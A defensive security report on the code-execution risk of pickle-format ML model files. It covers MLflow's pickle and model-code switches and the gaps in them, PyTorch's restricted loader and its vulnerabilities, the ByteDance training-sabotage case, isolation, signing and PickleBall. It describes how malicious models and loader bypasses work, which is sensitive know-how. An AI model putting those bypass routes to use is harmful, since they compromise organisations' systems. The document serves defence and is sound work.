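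A code check cannot identify which file a program will load, and the call that loads the pickle may be inside a library. For example, a production program that uses MLflow may load whichever model has the alias "champion" with a single line that doesn't mention pickle. When the program runs, MLflow reads the model's settings to select which library's loading code to use. AWS points out that testing a running program can reveal problems of this kind.

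A download proxy is a server that fetches models from a hub for staff and can refuse some of them. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from a company that sells such a proxy, includes two sample rules. One rejects any Hugging Face model unless Hugging Face's own security scan has finished with the result "SAFE".

Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied from popular new repositories, 3,704 (39%) had a "caution" or "unsafe" label or no scan result. A proxy applying this rule file by file would reject all of these, although the team found nothing malicious in the 706 it inspected by hand. The rule would also admit some malicious models, since Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the fake Qwen2 model that opened a reverse shell.

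Cloudsmith's other rule rejects models by file extension. Its list of 16 extensions includes .pkl, .joblib, .pt and .bin, but also .gguf, a format that does not use pickle. The list omits .tar and .npz, which can both contain pickle. Anyone can also bypass the rule by renaming a file.

The extension rule also rejects a whole model if any of its files has a listed extension. Many popular repositories keep an old pickle file next to the safetensors version, so the rule would block models that staff could load safely. A proxy that withheld only the pickle file would avoid this.

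Neither sample rule takes the environment into account, and a request for a model doesn't automatically include where someone will use it. One solution is to run two proxies with different rules, one for research and one for production, and to block direct connections from production machines to the hub. Models that staff train themselves still don't pass through either proxy.

### The registry and the promotion gate

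The registry receives both downloaded models and models trained in-house, so a check at upload can cover both. Upload is also convenient because the person who saved the model is available to save it again in another format.

MLflow has an optional registry setting that rejects a new model version if its source address does not match a given pattern. An organisation could use it to accept only models from the folder where approved training jobs save their results. However, the setting checks only the address, so it would accept a pickle file in that folder.

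A check at upload can read the files themselves, but someone may change them afterwards. Lutra Security's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed this in MLflow servers that handle file storage for their users. The server did not check permissions on one upload route, so one user could overwrite another's model. A registry can detect such changes by recording each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, and comparing it with a hash computed later.

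The promotion gate handles far fewer models than the registry, so it can run slower checks. The following pseudocode shows a rule that decides whether to allow a model based on its content and target environment. The rule could run at the gate or at any other point with access to the files.

```
formats = identify every file by its bytes,
          including files inside archives

if environment is "production":
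    allow only if every format is safetensors, ONNX or JSON

if environment is "research":
    if any format is pickle or unknown:
        allow only on an isolated machine
    otherwise:
        allow
```

The production rule lists the allowed formats and blocks every other file, including any whose format can't be identified. A rule that blocked only recognised pickle files could miss the oldest pickle versions, which have no recognisable opening byte. The list also excludes Python scripts, which can carry an attacker's code just as pickle files can.

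The value of "environment" must come from the machine or account that requests the model. If it came from a label that the uploader could edit, a researcher could get a pickle file into production by changing the label.

The gate protects production only if every model has to pass through it. In MLflow, an organisation can allow only the account that runs the gate to move the production alias. The gate can also record the hash of every file it approves, so that the production machine can check files against those hashes before loading anything.

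### MLflow's pickle switch and its gaps

The loader is the last point of control, and it can block a pickle file that has bypassed all the earlier checks. MLflow's experience shows how hard it is to cover every way of loading a model.

In June 2024, GitLab's *CVE-2024-37053* recorded a flaw that let a malicious scikit-learn model in MLflow run code on a user's computer. According to SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*, MLflow's developers responded to a family of such reports by adding an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. If an administrator sets this variable, MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION, to false, MLflow is supposed to stop with an error instead of loading a model saved with pickle or cloudpickle.

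An environment variable lets the rule differ between production and research machines that run the same code and the same version of MLflow. Administrators can set the variable to false on production machines and leave it unchanged on research machines.

MLflow has a separate component, called a flavor, for each machine-learning library it supports. Each flavor has its own loading code, and the switch for disabling pickle worked only if that code checked it. The scikit-learn flavor did, but the flavor for statsmodels, a statistics library, did not. It called a statsmodels function that loads pickle, so a malicious model could run code even on a machine where an administrator had turned pickle off.

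Mend.io's *WS-2026-0057* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, rates this flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. The flaw affected every MLflow version from 2.1.0 until 3.15.0, which added the missing check. Organisations that never used statsmodels for their own models could also be at risk if they had the library installed, because a model's own settings determine which flavor loads that model.

Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) lists fixes for three gaps besides the one in the statsmodels flavor. The fixes are in versions 3.17.0 and 3.18.0, which came out in October and November 2026.

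| What MLflow was loading | What was wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| statsmodels models | The flavor did not check the switch | 3.15.0 |
| Models from Paddle, a neural-network library | The flavor did not check the switch | 3.17.0 |
| PyTorch models in the pt2 format | MLflow did not look for unsafe pickle inside the file | 3.17.0 |
| PyTorch models saved with pickle | MLflow imported a module named in the model before it checked the switch | 3.18.0 |

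MLflow offers pt2 as a pickle-free way to save PyTorch models, but MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* explains that PyTorch's own function for opening a pt2 file loads parts of it with unrestricted pickle. When an administrator has turned model code off, MLflow therefore checks that PyTorch's restricted loader would accept every part before opening the file. MLflow refuses the file if the PyTorch version is older than 2.10, because the restricted loader in those versions has known vulnerabilities.

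The last case in the table matters because importing a module runs its top-level code. A check after the import may be too late, even if it stops the pickle from loading.

SecureLayer7 attributes the statsmodels flaw to developers not adding the check to every flavor. Developers could repeat the mistake whenever they add a flavor or a new way to load a model. An organisation can test for it by saving a harmless pickled model with every flavor installed in production, turning the switch off, and confirming that none of the models load. This test would have revealed the statsmodels flaw, and it is worth repeating after each MLflow upgrade.

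### From blocking pickle to blocking a model's code

A pickle switch also leaves open other ways for a model to run code. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report*, published on 8 September 2026, describes one that has existed since MLflow's first version. A model's settings file can name a Python module for MLflow to import, and that module can come from the model's own folder. Whoever controls the model can therefore run code, without using pickle, on the machine that loads it. Neither a pickle switch nor a scan for pickle opcodes would stop this.

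Eight weeks later, MLflow 3.18.0 added a broader setting, MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION. When an administrator sets it to false, MLflow blocks the models in the table as well as pickle and cloudpickle models.

| What MLflow also refuses | What could run during loading |
|---|---|
| Any model loaded through PyFunc, MLflow's general-purpose loader | The Python module named in the model's settings |
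| Models saved with a folder of extra code | Modules in that folder |
| "Models From Code", which people save as Python source files | The source file |
| Models in a folder that Python searches for modules, such as the current one | The model's own files, if Python imports them |
| Models with custom parts for Transformers, Hugging Face's model library | Code saved with the model |
| Models for LlamaIndex, a toolkit for language-model applications, whose settings name objects to create | The classes named in the settings |

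The first row has the largest practical effect. PyFunc gives programs a single way to load models from any supported library, and MLflow's command for serving models depends on it. With the new switch off, that command stops working, even for models with weights in a safe format. The team has to load each model with the function for its flavor, such as PyTorch, and may have to rewrite its serving program.

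In the third row, two of MLflow's recommendations conflict. For custom Python models and for LangChain, another toolkit for language-model applications, MLflow recommends Models From Code as the way to avoid pickle. A reviewer can read such a model more easily than a series of opcodes, but loading it still runs its Python file. The model therefore complies with a ban on pickle but not with a ban on code supplied by the model.

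An organisation has to choose between banning only pickle and banning all model code. A ban on pickle lets it keep custom models whose source code someone has reviewed, but the review must cover every file that comes with the model. A ban on all model code is easier to state and removes more routes for an attack, but it rules out many custom models. A compromise is to move the custom code into the production program, where it goes through the usual software review. The model can then contain only weights or a computation graph.

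The new switch also affects saving, because MLflow normally loads a model while saving it to work out which Python packages the model needs. If the switch blocks the load, MLflow logs a warning and records only a default list of packages. Unless the person saving the model lists the required packages by hand, production may lack a package that the model needs.

By default, the switch allows models to run code. MLflow gives backward compatibility as the reason. As the table shows, with a stricter default, every program that loads models through PyFunc would stop working after an upgrade. MLflow's documentation says to allow model code only for models from trusted sources, but the default allows it for every model, which leaves a machine unprotected if its administrator doesn't know about the switch.

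MLflow has deprecated the old switch, but it still works and still blocks only pickle. An administrator who turned pickle off with it before upgrading to 3.18.0 has to set the new variable to block the rest. It's safest to set the variable in the shared configuration from which the organisation builds all its production machines, so that nobody has to remember it for each one.

### The exemption for Databricks

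Setting both variables to false does not block pickled models on Databricks' own systems. In Databricks Runtime, the software on which customers run their code, and in Databricks Model Serving, MLflow skips most of these checks and always loads PyFunc models, pickled models, models with a code folder, Models From Code and models in a folder that Python searches.

The one exception to the Databricks exemption is pickled results from model evaluations, which MLflow rejects there too if either variable is false. The exemption predates the new switch, since the check that version 3.15.0 added for statsmodels already exempted Databricks.

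MLflow's stated reason for the exemption is that Databricks keeps model files in managed storage, which protects them from unauthorised modification. This protection is meant to stop an attacker from adding malicious code to a file after it has been saved. The platform therefore relies on file integrity instead of restricting file formats.

There is a good case for this approach. Production already runs source code written by the organisation's own staff. If a reviewed training program saved a pickle file and nobody has altered the file since, it should be about as trustworthy as the program. The organisation can then keep models that are hard to convert. Integrity checks also protect files in safe formats, where an attacker could change the weights to make a model give wrong answers.

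But an unchanged file can still be malicious. If the original author put harmful code in a model before uploading it to a hub, secure storage will preserve that code. An attacker who gains control of a training job, for instance through a malicious package on the training machine, can also put harmful code in storage, because the job has permission to save its results. A digital signature has the same limit. The table compares the two kinds of control.

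| What the attacker does | Does a ban on pickle help? | Does an integrity check help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds code to a pickle file in storage | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the weights in a stored safetensors file | No | Yes |
| Uploads a malicious pickle to a hub | Yes | No |
| Takes over a training job and saves a malicious pickle | Yes | No |
| Takes over a training job and trains the model to misbehave | No | No |

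Integrity protection also has to cover every copy of a file until it is loaded. NVD's *CVE-2026-4137*, a May 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in the temporary folders where MLflow put downloaded models. Before version 3.11.0, MLflow let other users of the same machine or shared drive write to some of these folders, so they could alter a pickled model between download and loading.

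NVD calls this "particularly critical" where machines share a network drive, and gives Databricks, which turns such drives on by default, as an example. The entry describes a flaw and does not report an attack. MLflow has since fixed it, though an earlier fix for the same type of flaw was incomplete. The flaw still weakens the argument for the exemption, because managed storage cannot protect a copy that has left it. Comparing the copy's hash with the recorded one just before loading would catch most changes to that copy, provided that the attacker cannot also change the recorded hash.

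Checking integrity is therefore a reasonable substitute for a format ban when an organisation trains its own models on machines that it protects as carefully as production. It works poorly for models from a hub, because the organisation knows nothing about the machine that saved the file. Databricks customers who bring in outside pickle models cannot rely on MLflow's switches to block them, so they need to enforce a ban earlier, at download, upload or promotion.

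The two controls also work well together. AWS recommends using safer formats where possible and checking the source and integrity of any remaining pickle files, "even those considered trusted". SecureLayer7 told MLflow users who could not upgrade immediately to turn the pickle switch off and also to restrict who could write to the model store, because the switch did not cover statsmodels.

### Published advice and documented practice

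Hugging Face advises other organisations not to use pickle in production, but its own site still accepts pickle files. It scans and labels them, and says it also had to strengthen the security of the areas where models run and separate them from its other systems. It describes this compromise as a burden on its engineering and security teams, and complains that large technology and security companies have been "largely silent" about helping with solutions.

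AWS's post contains advice and sample code, but not the rule Amazon applies to its own models. Cloudsmith has a product to sell, and its rules are examples for customers to adapt. Databricks has the clearest documented practice for production, which is the opposite of a ban because its model-serving system loads pickle regardless of how the switches are set.

None of these companies names an organisation that blocks pickle in production while allowing it in research. They also don't report how many models such a rule stops, how often staff ask for exceptions, or whether it has prevented an attack. The arguments for the rule rest on how pickle works and on the flaws researchers have found, rather than on measured results.

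### Exceptions to a ban

Some models and related files have no practical alternative to pickle. For example, a bank might use SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, to explain why a model rejected a loan application. MLflow saves SHAP's explainer objects with pickle, and according to MLflow, saving the model inside the explainer in a safer format would not make the whole file safe. The bank could therefore convert its loan model and still need a pickle file to explain the model's decisions.

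If the bank needs explanations only for occasional reviews, staff can run the explainer on an isolated research machine instead of in production. If customers need an explanation immediately, the bank can run the explainer as a separate service that receives the application data and returns the explanation. That service needs no access to the customer database or to other systems' credentials, which limits what malicious code in the explainer could reach.

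A separate service is also necessary because MLflow's switch applies to a whole running program and cannot be set for a single file. If the bank allowed model code in its main prediction program so that the explainer could load, that program would accept every other pickled model too.

An exception to the ban should identify one file by its hash, so that it doesn't also cover later versions or a replacement with the same name. It should also record who trained the model, where they trained it, and who approved the exception. For a model from a hub, the approver has to rely on inspecting the file, because the organisation cannot check the training job.

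Exceptions also need an end date, since the reason for them may disappear. For example, MLflow can now save models from DSPy, a library for building language-model programs, without pickle if the DSPy version is later than 3.1.0. A team that received an exception while using an older version could upgrade, save the model again and give up the exception. Without an end date, nobody has a reason to check whether the exception is still needed, and production may keep loading pickle long after it has to.

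## Why research keeps pickle and what that exposes

Pickle saves researchers a lot of work. But research machines can hold training data, unreleased models and passwords, so exempting them from a ban is reasonable only if staff load untrusted files in an isolated environment.

### What researchers gain

Pickle can save almost anything in one line of code, which is especially useful for experiments. An experiment might combine a half-trained model with a word list, a preprocessing class written that morning and a record of which examples to skip. To save all this in a safer format, the researcher would have to choose a way to store each part and revise those choices whenever the experiment changed.

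Checkpoints are a common example. This PyTorch code saves one, using pickle for everything except the raw tensor data:

```
torch.save({"weights": model.state_dict(),
            "optimiser": optimiser.state_dict(),
            "step": 12000,
            "torch_random": torch.get_rng_state(),
            "numpy_random": numpy.random.get_state()},
           "checkpoint.pt")
```

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, so its state can take up twice as much space as the model itself. If they aren't saved, the optimiser has to rebuild them after a restart, and the model may get worse for a while. The last two entries hold the state of random-number generators, which programs use for tasks such as shuffling training data. If a resumed run shuffles the data differently, a researcher comparing it with another run can't easily tell whether a difference in results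 came from the experiment or from chance.

A team could store the same checkpoint as a safetensors file and a JSON file, so here pickle mostly saves effort. Even PyTorch's restricted loader accepts most of the checkpoint's contents. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki told users that they would have to approve some other objects, including NumPy arrays like the one in the last entry, and that they would have to turn the restriction off to load a whole saved model.

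Pickle is harder to avoid when somebody else saved the model. Kellas and colleagues give the example of ner-english-fast, a model with more than a million downloads that finds names in English text. Its documentation tells users to load it with the flair library, which turns off PyTorch's restricted loader because the model needs functions the loader blocks. The team confirmed that the model was harmless by reading the operations in its pickle file and then flair's source code. A researcher who wants to compare five such models in an afternoon won't do that for each one, or wait for someone to convert them.

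The only surviving copy of a model from a published experiment may be a pickle file, and a researcher who wants to check the result has to load it with the old, unpatched libraries. This is another reason to isolate the work from other systems.

### What research machines hold

The argument for exempting research assumes that a malicious file does less damage there than in production. This is true of a spare machine with nothing on it, but many research machines hold valuable things.

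| What the machine holds or can reach | What malicious code could do |
|---|---|
| Credentials for model hubs, cloud storage and the model registry | Log in elsewhere, or publish a model under the organisation's name |
| Training data, sometimes including customer records | Copy the data, or alter examples so that later models learn the wrong thing |
| Unreleased weights | Copy a model that took months to train |
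| A large computing cluster | Use its processors, or disrupt colleagues' training |

A production machine may have less access than a research machine because it usually needs only one model and the inputs for each prediction. An attack on a production machine can reach customers immediately, while an attack on research may go unnoticed for months and affect every model trained in that time.

Researchers have broad access partly because their work requires it. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains that people who debug training across many machines routinely alter library source code and patch PyTorch. Colleagues in the ByteDance research group it describes could reportedly also read and write files in each other's folders, which saved them from copying several terabytes. The company's security staff were watching for outside intruders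 and data leaks, not for one colleague sabotaging another's experiment.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier. Its statement, quoted by Futurism, said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. ByteDance said this had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also called rumours about 8,000 GPUs (the processors used for training) and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

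ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Mo and Goh, Reuters, 2024). A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, but rejected the larger claim and ByteDance's demand for a public apology, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (*被字节开除实习生估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

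Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, quotes a company insider as saying that Tian at first denied the accusation and blamed another intern. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with a colleague's program. Several former colleagues then published a much more serious account under their own names. The table compares the three versions.

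| | ByteDance's internal notice | Tian in 2026 | Former colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training | Stopped or froze one intern's program about five times | Altered shared weights and PyTorch files, and disrupted two projects |
| Reason given | Anger at how the team shared out resources | Anger that the other intern was stopping people's programs | Computing power going to another project |

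The claim that Tian hid code in checkpoints rests on weaker evidence. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* translates a 2024 statement in which anonymous people who said they were his colleagues accuse him of using a checkpoint to open a "login backdoor", a hidden way into the machines. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, relays a Chinese report that he exploited a flaw in Hugging Face to put code into shared models, but Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* lists a similar claim among online rumours. PyTorch's mikaylagawarecki cited the case as a recent example of pickle's danger. ByteDance's statement and notice, as the press reported them, mention altered code but not checkpoints.

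The colleagues' 2026 account suggests that most of the damage did not require pickle. According to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the damage began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Someone had altered the weights of a language model that the project kept in a shared folder, but the weights' usual statistics still looked normal. The project produced meaningless images for weeks, until its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the weights from Hugging Face.

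The trouble then moved to Goku, a larger video project. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find the cause of failures that looked like ordinary hardware faults. One machine in a hundred would fail, then pass every test when run alone. On 30 July, an engineer found altered PyTorch code on a training machine, and login records showed that Tian was the only person besides its owners who had used the machine. The colleagues say Tian had attended the daily meetings about the failures. iFeng reported that neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations.

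If this account is accurate, a ban on pickle would have stopped very little of the sabotage. The attacker needed write access to shared files and administrator rights on other people's machines. An industry insider quoted by Yicai likewise blamed ByteDance for not separating permissions.

The case also supports keeping research and production separate, since ByteDance said the damage never reached its commercial projects. But it doesn't support treating research as the low-risk side, because a research team may have lost months of work.

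### Isolating research loading

An organisation can reduce the risk by loading untrusted pickle files in a container, an isolated environment that has its own files and can access only the parts of the machine that an administrator allows. For example, a researcher who wants to test a pickled image classifier from a hub can split the work into two jobs. The first downloads the file without loading it. The second starts a container with no network connection and read-only access to the file and 1,000 test images. It loads the model inside the container, writes the predictions as plain text to an empty folder, and then deletes the container.

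Each part of this arrangement limits a different kind of harm.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable container | Lasting changes to the machine, and programs that keep running after the test | Damage during the test, and escape through a flaw in the operating system |
| No outbound network | Stolen data leaving the machine, remote control, and downloads of more malware | Damage to any files the container can change |
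| No standing credentials (passwords or keys that are always present) | Logins to other systems | Misuse of access the container already has, such as its GPU |
| Read-only mounts (shared folders the container can read but not change) | Tampering with shared data, code and models | Copying of anything in those folders |
| Separate accounts for each person or job | Access to colleagues' files and programs | Damage to whatever that account owns |

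The measures work best together. Without a network connection, for instance, code that reads a folder of customer records can't easily send them anywhere. Blocking network access would also have stopped the outside connections that some of Ali and Case's malicious models made. Some of those models acted only after loading, so the whole test has to run inside the container.

The results can also carry an attack out of the container. If the container saves them as a pickle file, malicious code can add instructions that run when the researcher opens the file on an ordinary workstation. Saving the results as plain text avoids this, but the code could still have falsified the predictions, so an unusually good score from an unknown model is worth checking.

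Long training runs are harder to isolate than short tests because hundreds of machines may have to exchange data for weeks and save checkpoints to shared storage. The network rule then has to allow traffic between those machines while blocking everything else, and the job needs a folder it can write to.

Espejo, in *Building Secure AI Systems with Union's Defense-in-Depth Approach*, describes how his company's commercial platform runs each step of a workflow in its own container and gives passwords only to the tasks that request them. Its storage lets a job add files but not overwrite existing ones, which would have prevented the kind of tampering that the LlamaGen researchers described. The post is a vendor's account and includes no test of how well the isolation works.

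None of this stops an insider who has administrator rights on the machines that run the containers. Researchers need to patch PyTorch, but they can do so in their own containers, where the change doesn't affect anyone else's work.

### Choosing a route into production

Once a model passes its tests in research, staff can move it to production by copying the file, converting it in an isolated job, or retraining the model from reviewed code.

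| | Copy the file | Convert it in isolation | Train it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where any malicious code in the pickle runs | In production | In the conversion job | Nowhere, if the new training doesn't use the file |
| What happens to weights that someone has tampered with | They reach production | They reach production | New weights replace them |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Some engineering, plus a comparison of predictions | A full training run and a new evaluation |

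Copying is the only route that puts pickle files into production, so it needs an exception at the promotion gate. Copying makes sense for a few files that nobody can convert, such as the SHAP explainers that MLflow saves with pickle.

Converting a model normally requires loading the pickle, so the conversion job needs the same isolation as a test of an untrusted model. Malicious code in the pickle can alter the weights before the job saves them in the new format, producing a file that is safe to load but might give wrong answers. A separate job that never opens the pickle should therefore compare the converted model's predictions with results that researchers recorded earlier. This will catch conversion errors and crude tampering, but probably not a change that affects only a few rare inputs.

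Retraining the model gives the most assurance, because reviewers can read the code and the organisation controls the machines. But each run produces a slightly different model, which somebody has to evaluate again. Retraining also removes less risk if it starts from a model downloaded from a hub, because the new model inherits whatever that model's developer put into the weights.

Retraining is usually the best choice for a small model that trains in minutes on the organisation's own data, while conversion is the practical option for a large model or one from a hub.

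### Hashes and signatures

Whichever route the organisation chooses, a hash recorded at approval lets production check that it is loading the same file. In Espejo's example, a training job records the hash of its model, and the program that makes predictions stops with an error if someone has swapped in a malicious pickle.

His example uses MD5, but it is possible to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. An insider could make one harmless and one malicious, submit the harmless one for approval, and later replace it with the other. The newer SHA-256 is a better choice.

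A digital signature protects even against an attacker who can change both the model file and its recorded hash. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the model can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

Signing a model is slightly more complicated than signing one document because a model may consist of dozens of large files. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues released a free tool for this in April 2025, with developers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which has since turned the tool's signature format into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OMS works with any model format, including pickle. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study*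 (2025), NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle have integrated it.

OpenSSF lets organisations sign models with their own keys or through Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, signers prove who they are by logging in to an existing account, so they don't have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, which a company may not want for unreleased models.

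The person checking a signature has to decide whose signature to accept, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with a valid key of their own. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's expected identity as well as the model.

Even a valid signature shows only who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since, so a malicious pickle that a trusted researcher signs by mistake will still run its code. In the sabotage that ByteDance's researchers described, checking signatures could have revealed the altered weights in the shared folder, but not the changes to PyTorch, unless the team had also signed and checked its software.

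Conversion creates a new file, which the signature on the research file doesn't cover. The conversion job can check the old signature, record the original file's hash, and sign the converted model under its own identity. If production accepts only that identity's signature, it will reject a pickle file signed only by a researcher. Staff can use the recorded hash to trace each production model back to its research file.

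## Loaders and scanners that make pickle safer

An organisation that has to keep some pickle files can reduce the risk by using restricted loaders and scanners. A restricted loader can stop a dangerous call during loading, while a scanner can only warn people before they load the file.

### PyTorch's weights_only loader

PyTorch 1.13 introduced a restricted loader, a separate version of the pickle machine that a program selects with the option `weights_only=True`. It originally allowed only basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, plus tensors and a few related PyTorch types, according to the developers' note, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*.

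A restricted loader that only replaces find_class still imports the callables it approves. PyTorch's loader never imports anything, as mikaylagawarecki explains. When an opcode names a callable, the loader looks up the name in its approved list and stops with an error if it isn't there. A file therefore can't run a module's top-level code by importing it.

Users can add to the list. Suppose a lab's text model contains a vocabulary, stored as an object of the lab's own class WordList. The default list doesn't include that class, so the load fails. The lab can find the missing name and approve it like this:

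```
torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt")
# returns ["mylab.text.WordList"]

from mylab.text import WordList
with torch.serialization.safe_globals([WordList]):
    model = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

The first command reads the file's opcodes without running them and lists every callable that still needs approval. It can miss types that are created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types. The last two lines approve WordList for a single load. A similar function, add_safe_globals, approves a class until the program ends or clears the list.

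Approving a callable is a security decision, because the file can then call it with any arguments its author chooses. WordList is harmless if it only stores words, but approving getattr would let a file reach other functions. PyTorch's error message includes a warning to approve only trusted items, but it also mentions the option of turning the restriction off, which takes less effort than reading a class's source code.

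A library can approve its own classes so that its users don't have to. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a function that does this for Megatron Core, a library for training large language models. The same module has an even more restrictive loader for a pickle embedded in one part of a checkpoint.

PyTorch's restricted loader was off by default for its first few years. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and changed it in 2.6. The restriction still doesn't apply if a program sets weights_only=False or supplies its own pickle module.

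Administrators can make every call to PyTorch's load function use the restricted loader, without editing the program, by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. This overrides even calls that set `weights_only=False`. Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, removes the restriction from calls that don't specify `weights_only`, so production machines should not have it set.

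### Why the installed version matters

The restricted loader has had two serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes one that let a malicious file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with weights_only=True. The entry rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The researcher who reported the flaw pointed out that PyTorch's security page had described this setting as safe, so users who followed that advice were exposed. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.

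The other flaw affected every version before 2.10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader did not properly check the targets of some opcodes or the declared sizes of tensors. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-24747*, includes a January 2026 US government assessment that found no sign of exploitation.

| PyTorch version | Restricted loader | Could a malicious file get past it? |
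|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Off by default | Yes, through either flaw |
| 2.6 up to 2.10 | On by default | Possibly, by corrupting memory |
| 2.10 and later | On by default | Not through these flaws |

Flaws like these are why MLflow requires PyTorch 2.10 for pt2 files when model code is turned off.

An organisation can't assume that its machines have a safe version of PyTorch. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of its operating system as vulnerable. Bookworm supplies PyTorch 1.13.1, in which the restricted loader is off by default, and trixie supplies 2.6.0.

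PyTorch warns that even with the current loader, a file can exhaust the machine's memory or processing time, and that memory corruption may still be possible. A tensor can also cause problems after loading. For example, if it holds positions in another array, invalid positions could make the program read or write outside that array.

### Harmless models that the loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues tested how many public models the restricted loader would reject. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle, listed the callables in each file without loading it, and compared them with PyTorch's default list. Of the 1,426 repositories they could download and analyse, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the loader would refuse. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in the previous month.

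The figure may overstate how many models are unusable, because a repository was counted if even one of its files was refused. For instance, Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves training settings in a pickle file that uses getattr. A repository could be counted because of that file even if its weights load normally.

Only 36 callables caused all the refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Allowing a short list of reviewed callables might therefore make many of these models loadable, although some callables, such as getattr, are too powerful to approve.

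The flair library turns this loader off by setting weights_only=False in its code. Hugging Face's *flair/ner-multi* page lists six imports in the pickle file for one flair model, including flair's own Dictionary class. Flair's maintainers could have added such classes to the approved list, as NVIDIA did for its library.

HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) treats this as a vulnerability, with a severity of 8.4 out of 10. The company wrote to flair's maintainers in December 2025 and again in February 2026. It had received no reply when it published the report on 26 February, and the latest version of flair still had the setting.

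Flair's users don't see the setting because it is inside a function they call to load a model. Upgrading PyTorch doesn't change it. An administrator can override it with PyTorch's environment variable, but flair's models will then fail to load until somebody approves the classes they need.

The variable also has no effect on code that loads pickle without PyTorch. NVD's *CVE-2026-76843* (2026) describes an example in flair 0.15.0 and 0.15.1, whose installation packages still contain a module that loads files with joblib and ordinary pickle. An earlier vulnerability record listed 0.15.0 as fixed because flair had dropped the feature. However, the maintainers had removed the module only from the documentation, so a program could still import it.

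### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load models like flair's without allowing unrestricted pickle. PyTorch applies one default allowlist to every file, whereas PickleBall creates one for each type of model by analysing the source code of the library that defines it.

The user first specifies which class the model should belong to. PickleBall puts that class in a queue and examines each queued class until none remain. If a class has a \_\_reduce\_\_ method, PickleBall permits files to import and call the function that the method returns, and queues the types of that function's arguments. For any other class, it permits files to import the class and create objects of it, and queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.

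Take the small invented library from the PickleBall paper, in which a Model object contains a Tensor.

| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No \_\_reduce\_\_ method, and an attribute of type Tensor | Importing Model and creating Model objects |
| Tensor | A \_\_reduce\_\_ method that returns read_weights_to_tensor | Importing and calling read_weights_to_tensor |

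The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text and needs no further permission. A pickle file for this model can now use only one class and one function. If an attacker adds a call to Python's function for running operating-system commands, PickleBall blocks it because that function is not on the list.

PickleBall enforces the list by replacing Python's pickle machine with a modified one. When a file tries to import something that isn't permitted, PickleBall puts a stub object on the stack instead of stopping. The stub only records the name of the blocked import, and any attempt to use the stub raises an error.

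The stubs are useful because source code analysis can't find everything. Some libraries let a researcher attach training details to a model after creating it, and the class definition doesn't mention them. Twelve of the flair models in the team's test contained such details but still loaded, because making predictions never used the stubs.

The team tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 files that earlier work had labelled malicious or that the team had built to bypass scanners. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked all 84. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless, so each loader had blocked 83 malicious files and wrongly blocked one more harmless file.

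The loaders differed in how many harmless models they accepted.

| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by weights_only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
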